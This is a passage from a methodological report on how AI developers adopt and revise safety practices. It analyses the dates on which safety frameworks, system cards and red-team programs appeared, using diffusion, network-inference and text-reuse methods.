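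Political scientists can pool policies from the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database (Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues, *SPID*), which covers 728 policies coded by topic. Nobody seems to have built an equivalent for AI developers. The nine areas in the British government's 2023 request would make a reasonable first list of practices, because officials chose them before most adoptions took place.

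If three practices each had eleven followers, pooling them would lower the smallest hazard ratio a researcher could expect to detect from 5.4 to about 2.7. This assumes that a company's speed on one practice is unrelated to its speed on the others, which is unlikely, because a company with a large policy team will probably adopt all three early. Three practices are also too few to estimate how much β varies between them, so the researcher would have to assume a value for that variation or choose a prior.

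### Dating the parts of a framework

Splitting each framework into its parts is a quicker way to get more adoptions to analyze. According to METR's table of nine elements, the eleven followers' frameworks contain 80 elements in total. If each counted as a separate adoption, the smallest detectable hazard ratio would be 1.9.

A researcher dates an element by coding every public version of a framework in order and recording the date of the first version that contains it. Zhu's study of revisions gives the version dates. The coder has to compare the full texts because outsiders struggle to interpret a revision without a change log, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out. A table of current contents doesn't give adoption dates. METR's December 2025 edition, for example, covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, so it shows that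 an element had been adopted by then but not when.

METR's original comparison, from August 2024, fills part of the gap. It found four important elements in the first versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies. For Naver and Magic, the dates below assume that the texts METR read in 2025 had not changed since publication.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Naver | Magic |
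|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | May 2024 | not yet | July 2024 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | May 2024 | mid-2024 | not yet |
| Security for model weights | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | May 2024 | not yet | July 2024 |
| Evaluation schedule | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | May 2024 | mid-2024 | July 2024 |

Every column contains a single date. OpenAI adopted all four elements, which Anthropic had already adopted, in one document published in December 2023. A model that treats them as four independent events counts one decision four times and greatly overstates the certainty of the result.

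The usual correction divides the number of adoptions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of elements per follower (7.3 here) and ρ measures how closely a company's dates for different elements resemble each other. In the table, ρ is close to 1, and at exactly 1 the 80 adoptions would count as about 11 independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, they would count as about 19, enough to detect a hazard ratio of about 3.6.

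Boehmke also advises checking how the components relate. Complements, where one is of little use without the other, may belong together as one component, while substitutes make each other unnecessary. The overlap between conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development suggests neither relationship. Nine of the twelve frameworks have the former and eight have the latter, so about six (9 × 8 / 12) would have both if the two were unrelated, and exactly six do. Thresholds and evaluation schedules look more like complements, since eight frameworks have both and about seven would by chance. But an overlap of eight or more would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

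The elements are more useful for studying revisions. If a company adds an evaluation schedule a year after first publishing its framework, that is a second decision with its own date, and the researcher can check what its rivals' frameworks contained at that point. The number of elements in a first version measures how thorough a company was rather than how soon it acted.

### Pairs of companies

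The study of pairs began with war. Researchers who wanted to know which countries fight each other used a row for each pair of countries in each year, called a dyad-year. Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, explain how Volden adapted the layout to policy diffusion in the study of children's health insurance mentioned earlier. Each row has a potential receiver *i*, which might copy, and a potential sender *j*, which it might copy from. The outcome is 1 if the receiver adopts a policy that the sender already had in the previous period. For companies and months, the chance of that outcome is:

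1 / (1 + e^−(κₜ + βxᵢⱼₜ + γvᵢₜ + δwⱼₜ))

The variables in x describe the relationship between the two companies, those in v describe the receiver, and those in w describe the sender. Researchers can therefore use the model to test whether companies follow rivals that share their customers, or whether they follow large companies regardless of who those companies' customers are.

The outcome variable measures only possible imitation. In an invented example from Gilardi and Füglister, Zurich changes its policy in 2002 to one that Geneva and Bern both had the year before. The data then contain two imitations, one of Geneva and one of Bern, although Zurich made one decision and may have copied neither.

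The same thing happens on a larger scale with safety frameworks, where each new adopter counts as imitating every company that had a framework in the month before. OpenAI counts as imitating one company, Google DeepMind two, Naver three and Magic four. The seven companies that published in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline, count as imitating five each. Eleven decisions are therefore counted as 45 imitations, 35 of them from that month.

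A worse problem is that the standard model tends to severely overstate how much states copy each other, as *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) showed algebraically and in simulations. Early adopters appear to lead and later adopters appear to follow them, even if every state acts independently. This happens because a state can only copy a policy from a state that already has it, so any trait that made some states adopt early will seem to have made them worth copying.

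His remedy is to keep a row only if the receiver still has something to copy from the sender. The twenty Seoul signatories form 380 ordered pairs, which gives 10,260 monthly rows from October 2023 to December 2025. The sender has a framework that the receiver lacks in only 1,837 of them.

The correction changes the answer about who leads. Compare Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies that published before the Seoul summit, with the other seventeen as senders:

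| Model | Imitations per row, first three | Imitations per row, the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.95% | 0.17% | 11 |
| Only pairs with something to copy | 3.4% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| The same pairs, compared within each month | equal | equal | 1 |

The ratio remains at 2.1 only because the companies that published in February 2025 could be copied only in the following ten months, when nobody adopted. Within any one month the ratio must be 1, because a new adopter counts as imitating every earlier adopter equally. So with a single practice that companies either have or lack, the corrected model cannot show which sender the followers copied. Relationships between companies, such as shared customers, can still matter, as in the exposure test described earlier.

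To learn more about senders, a researcher needs frameworks that differ in content. Volden could compare senders because he recorded six components of each state's programme. METR notes that Magic's and xAI's policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. If a study uses that reliance as its outcome, xAI counts as imitating Magic and not Anthropic. But xAI may prefer numbers for its own reasons, in which case neither company copied the other. Boehmke's correction removes impossible imitations from the data but not coincidences of this kind.

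### Inferring a network from dates

The models so far require the researcher to say in advance which relationships might carry influence. NetInf, an algorithm from computer science, tries to find the relationships from adoption dates alone. Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause (2010), in *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence*, designed it to trace how stories spread among blogs and news sites, which often don't say where they found a story. If one site tends to pick up stories soon after another, across many different stories, the algorithm infers a link between them. It works as follows:

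1. For each practice, list when each company adopted it.
2. Assume that a practice can pass from one company to another only forwards in time, and that quick copying is more likely than slow copying. In the simplest version, the probability falls in proportion to e^(−Δ/α), where Δ is the gap between the two adoptions and α sets how fast the probability fades.
3. Assume that each adopter took the practice from one source at most. The path of each practice is then a tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its branches.
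4. Score a proposed network by how well the best tree that uses its links explains each practice. An adoption that no link can explain has a small fixed probability, as if it came from outside.
5. Start with no links. Add the one that improves the score most, recalculate the others, and repeat until the network has as many links as the researcher asked for.

Checking every possible network would take far too long. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues proved that the step-by-step search comes close to the best answer, because a link never adds more to a larger network than to a smaller one.

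Suppose three firms adopt four practices in these months:

| Practice | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| System card | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Red-team program | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bug bounty | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Let α be one month, and let immediate copying be about 150 (e⁵) times as likely as an outside source. A link that explains an adoption after a gap of Δ months adds 5 − Δ to the log-likelihood, or nothing if Δ is 5 or more. (The full model also has a small penalty for each link that a practice fails to cross.) The link from A to B explains B's adoption of all four practices, with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 1 months, so it adds 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 15. The table shows what each link would add in each round.

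| Link | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 15 | already in | already in |
| B to C | 11 | 11 | already in |
| A to C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C to A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C to B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two rounds, the network is a chain in which B follows A and C follows B. A link from A to C would now add nothing, because B's more recent adoption always explains C's better. But the dates would be the same if A had influenced B and C directly and C had responded more slowly. A third round would add a link from C to A, based on a single practice.

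Even the best-supported link could be due to chance. If the three firms ignored one another and were equally quick to adopt, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the same firm in any given pair went first in all four practices. The chance of this happening in at least one of the three pairs is up to three in eight.

### How many practices the algorithm needs

Testing which of two companies adopts practices first gives a rough idea of how many practices are needed to detect influence. Suppose that influence makes a follower adopt after its leader in 75% of practices, where chance would give 50%. If the researcher names the pair beforehand, about 23 practices give an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. If the researcher searches all 380 ordered pairs of Seoul signatories and corrects for the number of tests, the same chance of detection requires about 77. Both figures assume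 that the two companies adopt every practice and that the practices are independent. A company that adopts everything sooner would also appear to lead, even if it influenced no one.

Researchers who study American states do have that many. In *Persistent Policy Pathways*, a 2014 draft of an article published the following year, Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke applied NetInf to 187 policies. They inferred a new network for each year from 1960 to 2009, using only adoptions from the previous 35 years so that no adoption could help predict itself. Each network had 300 links and drew on about 1,900 adoptions of about 120 policies. They chose the 35 years, the 300 links and an average delay of two years by testing which combination best predicted later adoptions.

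Only 10% to 20% of the links joined neighbouring states. Florida was among the top five sources in nearly every five-year period, though older rankings of innovative states had put it 12th or 13th. It was the first adopter less often than New York or California, so a ranking by speed alone would miss its importance as a source. But those two states usually never adopted the policies that Florida started, which made Florida the best explanation for later adoptions.

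Desmarais and colleagues then checked the network in two ways. First, they searched newspapers for laws "modeled after" another state's. The states that journalists named more often also had more outgoing links, with a correlation of 0.70 (0.50 on a log scale, which reduces the weight of New York and California). Second, they took five published models and added a count of how many of each state's sources had already adopted the policy. This improved the fit of four of the five models. In the lottery model, the average predicted chance of adopting in a given year rose from about 1% when none of a state's sources had adopted to 25% when seven had.

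NetInf uses only adoption dates, so it can't distinguish influence from resemblance. When Desmarais and colleagues simulated states that adopted policies purely because of their own characteristics, the algorithm still drew links between them. In the real network, states with similar ideologies were more likely to be linked, which would be true whether they copied each other or just wanted the same laws. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* introduces a later method that infers the network inside an ordinary event history model, so the links have to explain something that the states' measured characteristics do not.

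Probably no more than ten AI safety practices have reliable adoption dates, far fewer than 120, and many of those dates cluster around the same summits. NetInf would still return a network, because it adds links until it reaches the number requested. For now, a researcher would do better to test a few named pairs of developers.

### Shared wording

A framework's text can provide evidence of borrowing that its date can't. Two companies that face the same risks may independently write similar policies, but they are unlikely to write the same sentences. Text-reuse methods align two documents, adding points for matching words and subtracting them for mismatches and gaps. The highest-scoring stretch is the most likely to have been borrowed. Fridolin Linder and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures. In one of their checks, they found that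 states linked in the inferred diffusion network shared more text.

The excerpts METR collected contain a probable case of borrowing. At the highest level of biological and chemical risk, OpenAI's framework describes a model that can enable an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat" vector. Microsoft's framework uses the same seven words for its highest level. Both documents also use the labels "high" and "critical", and Microsoft's four-level scale, from low to critical, matches the one in OpenAI's December 2023 beta.

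METR quotes version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, two months after Microsoft's. A program that compared only those two texts would label OpenAI as the copier. As with the elements, the researcher has to find the first version in which each phrase appears. OpenAI's beta already had the four levels, so at least that structure seems to have come from OpenAI.

Other resemblances are weaker. Google DeepMind's framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon's sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", and the phrase they share is short but unusual. Amazon and Anthropic list nearly the same three threats (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research), but so does Microsoft, and METR found that these are the most common threats across all the frameworks. A text-reuse score should therefore give little weight to phrases and lists that most documents share. If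 the rarer matches are confirmed, they suggest that some companies that adopted in 2025 took their wording from OpenAI or Google DeepMind and not directly from Anthropic. That could be because Anthropic influenced its closest rivals and they influenced the rest, or because Anthropic had little influence.

Shared wording is good evidence against parallel invention, but it does not show that one company copied another's published document, because both may have used the same drafter. OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint safety board when OpenAI wrote its beta, so their common phrases could come from joint work. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and any other company it advised might use the same language. METR's consultations could also have led to shared wording in the earliest policies.

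A researcher can look for such a source by adding its publications to the comparison. If a passage shared by two frameworks also appears in an older METR document, the overlap is not evidence that either company read the other's framework. If the passage appears nowhere else, borrowing becomes more likely, although the comparison would miss a private draft that both companies had seen. This check will matter more for documents written since 2025, because California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both specify what a framework should describe. Companies that repeat the language of the law will closely resemble each other even if they never copied each other.

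## System cards and red-team programs

System cards give a researcher many more dates than safety frameworks do, because a company can publish a system card with every model it releases but can publish its first framework only once. Red-team programs give fewer usable dates, because a company can start one by forming an internal team, recruiting outside experts, joining a public event, or paying members of the public who find flaws, and each kind of start has its own date.

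### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of model cards, short documents that state what a machine-learning model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a paper posted in 2018 and presented in January 2019. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, treats that paper as the baseline. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole product, including its data and surrounding software. Meta's first example, in February 2022, explained how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI used the name that April for a document on the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2, and again in March 2023 for a long report on GPT-4.

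The dates in the table come from the developers' own papers and announcements. The loose rule counts any model card. The strict rule counts only a card or report that a developer published with a language model and that describes how testers attacked the model.

| Developer | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google | November 2019 | 6 December 2023 (Gemini 1.0) |
| OpenAI | 2019 (GPT-2) | 14 March 2023 (GPT-4) |
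| Meta | May 2022 (OPT) | 18 July 2023 (Llama 2) |
| Anthropic | 11 July 2023 (Claude 2) | 11 July 2023 (Claude 2) |
| xAI | November 2023 (Grok-1) | 20 August 2025 (Grok 4) |

Only Anthropic has the same date under both rules. If tests for bias and toxicity counted as well as tests for attacks, Google's strict date would move to May 2023, when Google published a report on PaLM 2. The rules also explain a disagreement about xAI's first model card. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says it was the August 2025 document, which is true only if the short technical card for Grok-1 doesn't count.

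### Whether the GPT-4 card sped others up

Under the loose rule, OpenAI's GPT-4 card can't have introduced Google or Meta to the practice, because both had already published cards. Under the strict rule, Anthropic followed 119 days after OpenAI, Meta after 126 days and Google after 267.

Suppose these three companies had ignored OpenAI and each had a constant daily chance of publishing, with an average wait of 12 months. The chance that at least two of them would publish within 126 days would be 21%. It would be 50% with an average wait of six months and 7% with an average wait of two years. As with frameworks, the result depends on how soon the companies would have acted alone.

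Earlier releases suggest that the companies were in no hurry to publish system cards. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without one in November 2022. Anthropic launched Claude without a card on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4 with one, and Google launched its chatbot Bard without a card a week later. Anthropic's and Google's next major models, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, both came with model cards. That change is consistent with OpenAI's influence, but the companies may also have added cards because chatbots had just become commercial products, which a company has more reason to document than research models.

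Governments were also pressing for disclosure. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which included publishing reports on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of new models. Anthropic had released its card ten days earlier and Meta three days earlier, when both companies were presumably discussing the text of the commitments with officials.

Anthropic's own account doesn't point to OpenAI either. *Model reporting and information sharing*, an undated page from the period when Claude 2 was its latest model, describes the company as a longstanding advocate of model cards and promises one with every future release. It also mentions data sheets and algorithmic audits, which come from the same academic work as Mitchell's proposal. The dates support the claim that reports of adversarial testing became normal among the leading developers within nine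 months of the GPT-4 card, but they are too weak to show that the card was the reason.

### One row for each release

First adoption is a poor outcome for a practice that a company can drop at its next release. The better unit is the release itself. A new clock starts whenever a company releases a model and stops when the card appears. The chance that company *i* publishes the card for release *r* in week *w*, if it has not done so already, is:

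1 − e^(−e^(κ_w + uᵢ + βxᵢᵣ))

The term κ_w depends on the time since the release. The release day should be its own period because most cards appear then. The term uᵢ is the company's general promptness, and xᵢᵣ is a characteristic of the release, such as whether rivals' latest models came with cards. A card published before the release counts as on time, and a release that still has no card is censored.

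This layout has two advantages over the framework models. Since uᵢ absorbs each company's habits, β can be estimated by comparing the same company's releases, which is impossible for an event that happens once. Releases also fall on different calendar dates, so a variable for the leader's move no longer cancels. But the estimate then assumes that nothing else changed on the date of that move, an assumption Imbens considered poor in his work on unemployment. If the researcher adds a term for each calendar quarter, most of the leader's effect disappears again.

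The data also contain less evidence about differences between companies than the number of releases suggests. Five companies with twelve releases each would supply 60 clocks. If the correlation between one company's releases were 0.5, the correction for clustered dates described earlier would reduce these to the equivalent of about nine independent clocks.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

The table lists ten releases from 2025, with the delay from release to card.

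| Release | Released | Card | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April | 5 April | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April | none | censored |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | 16 April | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 |
| xAI Grok 4 Fast | 19 September | 19 September | 0 |
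| xAI Grok 4.1 | 17 November | 17 November | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 18 November | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 11 December | 0 |

Six of the ten cards appeared on the release day, a hazard of 0.60. No card appeared in the next three weeks. Two of the remaining four came in the fourth week, and one of the last two in the sixth. Dropping GPT-4.1 because it has no card date would raise the on-time share from 60% to 67%. The sample is also biased, because late cards from famous companies make the news while on-time cards from small ones don't. These ten cases illustrate the method and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often cards are late.

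Each late or missing card involved a dispute about what the company owed. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but had not published one a week later. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Google regarded the model as a preview, planned a fuller report once per model family, and denied that it had broken its promises. OpenAI declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, gives the model's release date as 9 July. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noticed the missing card eight days later, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August.

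Google's position depends heavily on which release date is used. Its card came 22 days after the preview but two months before 17 June, when Google made the model generally available. The preview is the better starting point for a study of safety, because outsiders could already use the model.

The date a card was published is just as easy to misread. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 53 cards, but it dates them by their latest update. Using its date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27 June 2025, would turn a 22-day delay into 94 days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and its card is dated 13 October, so a reader can't tell whether Google published the card late or revised one that was on time. xAI also marks its Grok 4 card "last updated", so the delay was at most 42 days. The remedy is to search web archives for the earliest copy of each card.

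A list of system cards can't serve as the list of releases either, because it omits most models that never got a card. The researcher needs a separate record of releases and a rule for models that share a card. OpenAI covered GPT-5.2 with an *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and its *Deployment safety* page lists several newer models as addenda to the cards of older ones. An addendum could reasonably count as a card if it names the new model and reports new test results.

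xAI's record allows a small comparison of one company with itself. After the 42-day delay for Grok 4, it published xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on the day of release. Public criticism may have caused the change. But the European Union's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and xAI released its final risk management framework along with the Grok 4 card. The company may simply have set up a process that summer that made all later cards easy. Three releases can't separate these explanations.

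A per-release model can also test whether companies copy each other's lapses. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a "race to the bottom" after Google's delay, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card 20 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared without one. Yet OpenAI had already been late with its deep research card in February, before Google's lapse, and it published a full report on o3 and o4-mini two days after releasing GPT-4.1. OpenAI seems to have decided model by model, which doesn't fit a simple account of one company copying another. A proper test would replace x with the share of rivals' recent releases that had cards on time, and would need several years of releases.

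### What the cards contain

A statistical model with only "published" and "not published" as outcomes would miss most of the recent change in system cards. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, and Bankston called it "meager". Meta's card for Llama 4 was on time but equally thin, according to Kahn and Nolan. *AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered technical categories, but often fewer than half covered safety-critical ones.

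*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the best-known measure of what developers disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall overstates any change in behaviour, because the 2025 edition added indicators and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. To measure change, a researcher would have to apply the same indicators to the same companies in both years. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored all ranked in the middle. The index suggests that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high, which would fit emulation better than learning.

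Cards for image and video generators are much less common. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child abuse material, audited 14 widely used generators and found no public card for several of the most popular, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine. Only OpenAI's Sora models had cards with sections on child safety. The audit covered documents, not safeguards, so a company without a card may still have taken precautions. xAI published cards for its language models but not for its image generator, so a single adoption date for the company would be misleading.

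By 2026 it was often hard to decide which document to count. The blogger Zvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model has a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report. The newest card from xAI, now trading as SpaceXAI, is for Grok 4.5, and its stated primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities. Under the strict rule, a coder would have to check it for reported attacks before counting it. Names are also unreliable, since xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is called a model card in its own introduction.

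California's SB 53 ended the purely voluntary period for system cards too. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, every developer of frontier models, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a frontier model. Because the law forbids a delay between deployment and reporting for these models, researchers should analyse releases from 2026 separately. The law will also improve the data, since each report must state the model's release date.

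The law may itself result from the practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills, finds that the stricter proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53. As with the Seoul commitments, part of the law's effect may therefore come indirectly from what companies were already doing.

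Researchers could count compliance the way AI Accountability Lab did for a different document, the public summary of training data that the European Union requires. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found summaries for 39 models and judged that 20 others should have had one, so about two-thirds complied. Unlike lists of system cards, this count includes the missing documents.

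### When a red-team program begins

The dates below come mostly from company announcements. Under the first definition, a red-team program is an internal team whose job is to attack the company's AI systems. Under the second, it is a standing arrangement that lets outsiders attack them, such as a network of experts or a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws.

| Company | Internal team | Standing arrangement for outsiders |
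|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2018 | 12 October 2023 |
| Meta | by July 2020 | by December 2024 |
| Google | by 19 July 2023 | 26 October 2023 |
| Anthropic | by 26 July 2023 | by 8 August 2024 |
| OpenAI | 26 October 2023 | 19 September 2023 |

The order of adoption depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI comes last if adoption means building an internal team, but first if it means opening systems to outsiders, dated by the announcement of its Red Teaming Network. Microsoft moves from first to second. If Meta's outside arrangement was the last to start, the rank correlation between the two orders is −0.3, so knowing which companies built internal teams early doesn't help predict which opened their systems to outsiders early.

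"By" marks a date when a company described something that may already have existed. Google published a description of its AI red team on 19 July 2023 but did not say that the team was new. Meta's first date comes from a magazine article about an established team. Microsoft's comes from the company's own account, published in 2023, five years after the event. Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it was expanding its bounty for model safety, so a smaller version must have existed earlier. A later description of Anthropic's private bounty programs gives no start date.

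Counting one-off exercises would change the order again. OpenAI invited outside experts to test DALL·E 2 in early 2022 and more than 50 to test GPT-4 starting that August. Anthropic published a study in August 2022 for which it had paid crowdworkers to attack its models. Counting public events would produce a tie, because all five companies took part in the same challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023.

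A claim to have started AI red teaming is therefore hard to test until the claimant specifies which kind. Among these five, Microsoft has the best claim to have started the internal team and OpenAI the outside network, but neither date shows that anyone copied them.

### Before and after the White House commitments

The White House commitments are a good candidate for an outside influence because they explicitly include the practice. The first was to test models through internal and external red-teaming, and the fourth was to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Seven companies signed in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

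The commitments can't have caused Microsoft, Meta or Google to create their internal teams, which all existed before the announcement. The descriptions that Google and Anthropic published within a week of the announcement may show only that the companies had a reason to publicise work already under way.

The arrangements for outsiders look more promising. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google announced theirs 60, 83 and 97 days after 21 July, and none of the five companies is known to have had one in the six months before. OpenAI had opened a bug bounty in April 2023, but it covered ordinary security flaws and excluded harmful answers from the model. If each of the three dates were equally likely to fall in the six months before or the six months after, the chance that all three fell after would be one in eight. Including a full year beforehand would lower that to one in 27, but few of these companies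 had a chatbot on the market that early, so the extra months are weak evidence of how they would have behaved.

DEF CON, the British government's request for safety policies and the Bletchley summit also took place in the second half of 2023. When Google announced its bounty, it mentioned the commitment it had made at the White House. That mention is better evidence of influence than the dates of these three events, although a company also has an incentive to present existing plans as promises kept.

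To rule out a general rise in interest, a researcher would compare signatories with companies that did not sign. That comparison can't yet be made because almost every large American developer had signed by September 2023, and nobody appears to have compiled start dates for red-team programs at non-signatories such as Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The nearest substitute is to compare early and late signatories. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Counting their scores for individual companies gives this breakdown:

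| Public evidence by December 2024 | July 2023 signatories (7) | September 2023 signatories (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 6 | 1 |
| External red-teaming | 4 | 4 |
| Red-teaming of every risk named in the commitment | 2 | 0 |
| Bounty or contest that covers AI systems | 7 | 1 |

If the two groups were equally likely to have a bounty, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one in favour of the July group would occur about once in 800 tries. But the split is poor evidence that signing had an effect. The groups signed only about seven weeks apart and then had more than 15 months to act. Signing seven weeks earlier can't plausibly explain so wide a gap, so the gap must come mostly from differences between the companies. Wang and colleagues take a similar view, that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The gap nearly vanishes for external red-teaming,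 which half or slightly more of each group had evidence of doing.

The scores have other limits as a test of influence. They include no baseline from before July 2023, and the search covered anything a company had done since the start of that year, so work that predated the commitments could earn a point. A company could also score zero because it disclosed too little. Adobe said it did some internal red-teaming but got no credit because it didn't say which risks it tested. Two researchers scoring independently agreed on 76% of the first-round scores, and the group settled the rest by discussion. The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 23%, depending on whether Palantir scores zero or full marks. Anyone who reuses the scores should start from the published file for each company.

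Apple provides some evidence about companies that had not signed, because it waited a year before signing. It scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators, but it had already been a signatory for five months when it was scored, and one company can't serve as a comparison group.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did and what they would have done without it. For red teaming, these reports would provide the missing counterfactual, but companies have the most to gain from a flattering answer. Dated job advertisements, staff histories and contracts with outside testers would be harder to slant afterwards. A researcher could collect these records for both signatories and non-signatories and check which programs began before the summer of 2023.

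## Withdrawn, weakened and matched commitments

The framework models so far track each company only until the day it first publishes a framework. But a framework is a set of promises that the company can rewrite at any time. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in the fifth it dropped its best-known promise, to stop training or deploying models if its safeguards were inadequate.

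### Models for repeated revisions

A company that revises its framework goes straight back into the risk set, because it can revise it again. The simplest model for repeated events, the Andersen–Gill model, is a Cox model in which companies stay at risk after each event. The hazard of company *i*'s next revision on date *t* is:

h₀(t) × e^(βxᵢₜ)

The formula is the same for a first revision and an eighth, so the model assumes that one revision doesn't change the chance of another. The Prentice–Williams–Peterson model drops that assumption. It gives the *k*th revision its own baseline and can measure time from the company's previous revision, on date *s*:

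h₀ₖ(t − s) × e^(βxᵢₜ)

A company enters the risk set for its third revision only after making its second.

Anthropic lists the date of every version and describes most of the changes. The last column of the table is a judgement about the direction of the changes.

| Version | In force | Days since previous | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New governance rules; evaluations every six months instead of three; looser clause about rivals | Mixed |
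| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stronger |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | No pause pledge; new public reports and goals | Mixed |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer wording | Neither |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Trustees can request outside review and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
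| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | At least 200 staff, not all cleared staff, see unredacted reports; public reports must mark redactions | Mixed |

The first four revisions came 222 days apart on average, and the last four came 34 days apart. The most likely reason is that a complete rewrite needs corrections. Anthropic wrote version 3.1 partly because readers had pointed out unclear passages in 3.0. The Andersen–Gill model does not account for one revision leading to another. The Prentice–Williams–Peterson model does, but it needs several companies at each stage. Unless another developer has also revised three times, Anthropic is the only company in the risk set for its fourth revision and every later one. An event that only one company could have had adds nothing to the partial likelihood, so five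 of the eight revisions would not affect the estimates.

### Stronger, weaker or gone

Counting revisions also hides their direction. Suppose that in any quarter a company has a 10% chance of strengthening its framework, a 5% chance of weakening it and a 1% chance of withdrawing it. If a rival's example doubles the chance of weakening and halves the chance of strengthening, the chance of a change is still 16%, and a model that treats all changes as the same kind of event would show no effect.

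A competing-risks model gives each outcome its own hazard. With monthly rows, the chance that company *i* has outcome *k* in month *t* is:

e^(κₖ + βₖxᵢₜ) / (1 + sum over the three outcomes *j* of e^(κⱼ + βⱼxᵢₜ))

At the original rates, the company's first change within a year would be a strengthening in 31% of cases, a weakening in 16% and a withdrawal in 3%, with no change in the other 50%. A researcher who treated strengthenings and withdrawals as censored would put the chance of a weakening at 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. That figure is too high because it assumes the other two outcomes can't happen.

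There were eight main revisions up to and including version 3.0: four by Anthropic, two by Google DeepMind (4 February and 22 September 2025), one by OpenAI (15 April 2025) and one by xAI (August 2025). By the power formula used earlier, the smallest detectable hazard ratio is about 7 with eight events and about 6 with ten, even if the companies acted independently and half of them were exposed. If only four of the ten were weakenings, the hazard ratio for weakening would have to be about 16 to be detectable. Detecting a tripled hazard takes 26 weakenings, or roughly 80 revisions if one in three is a weakening. With eight or ten revisions, a researcher learns more from reading the texts side by side than from fitting either model.

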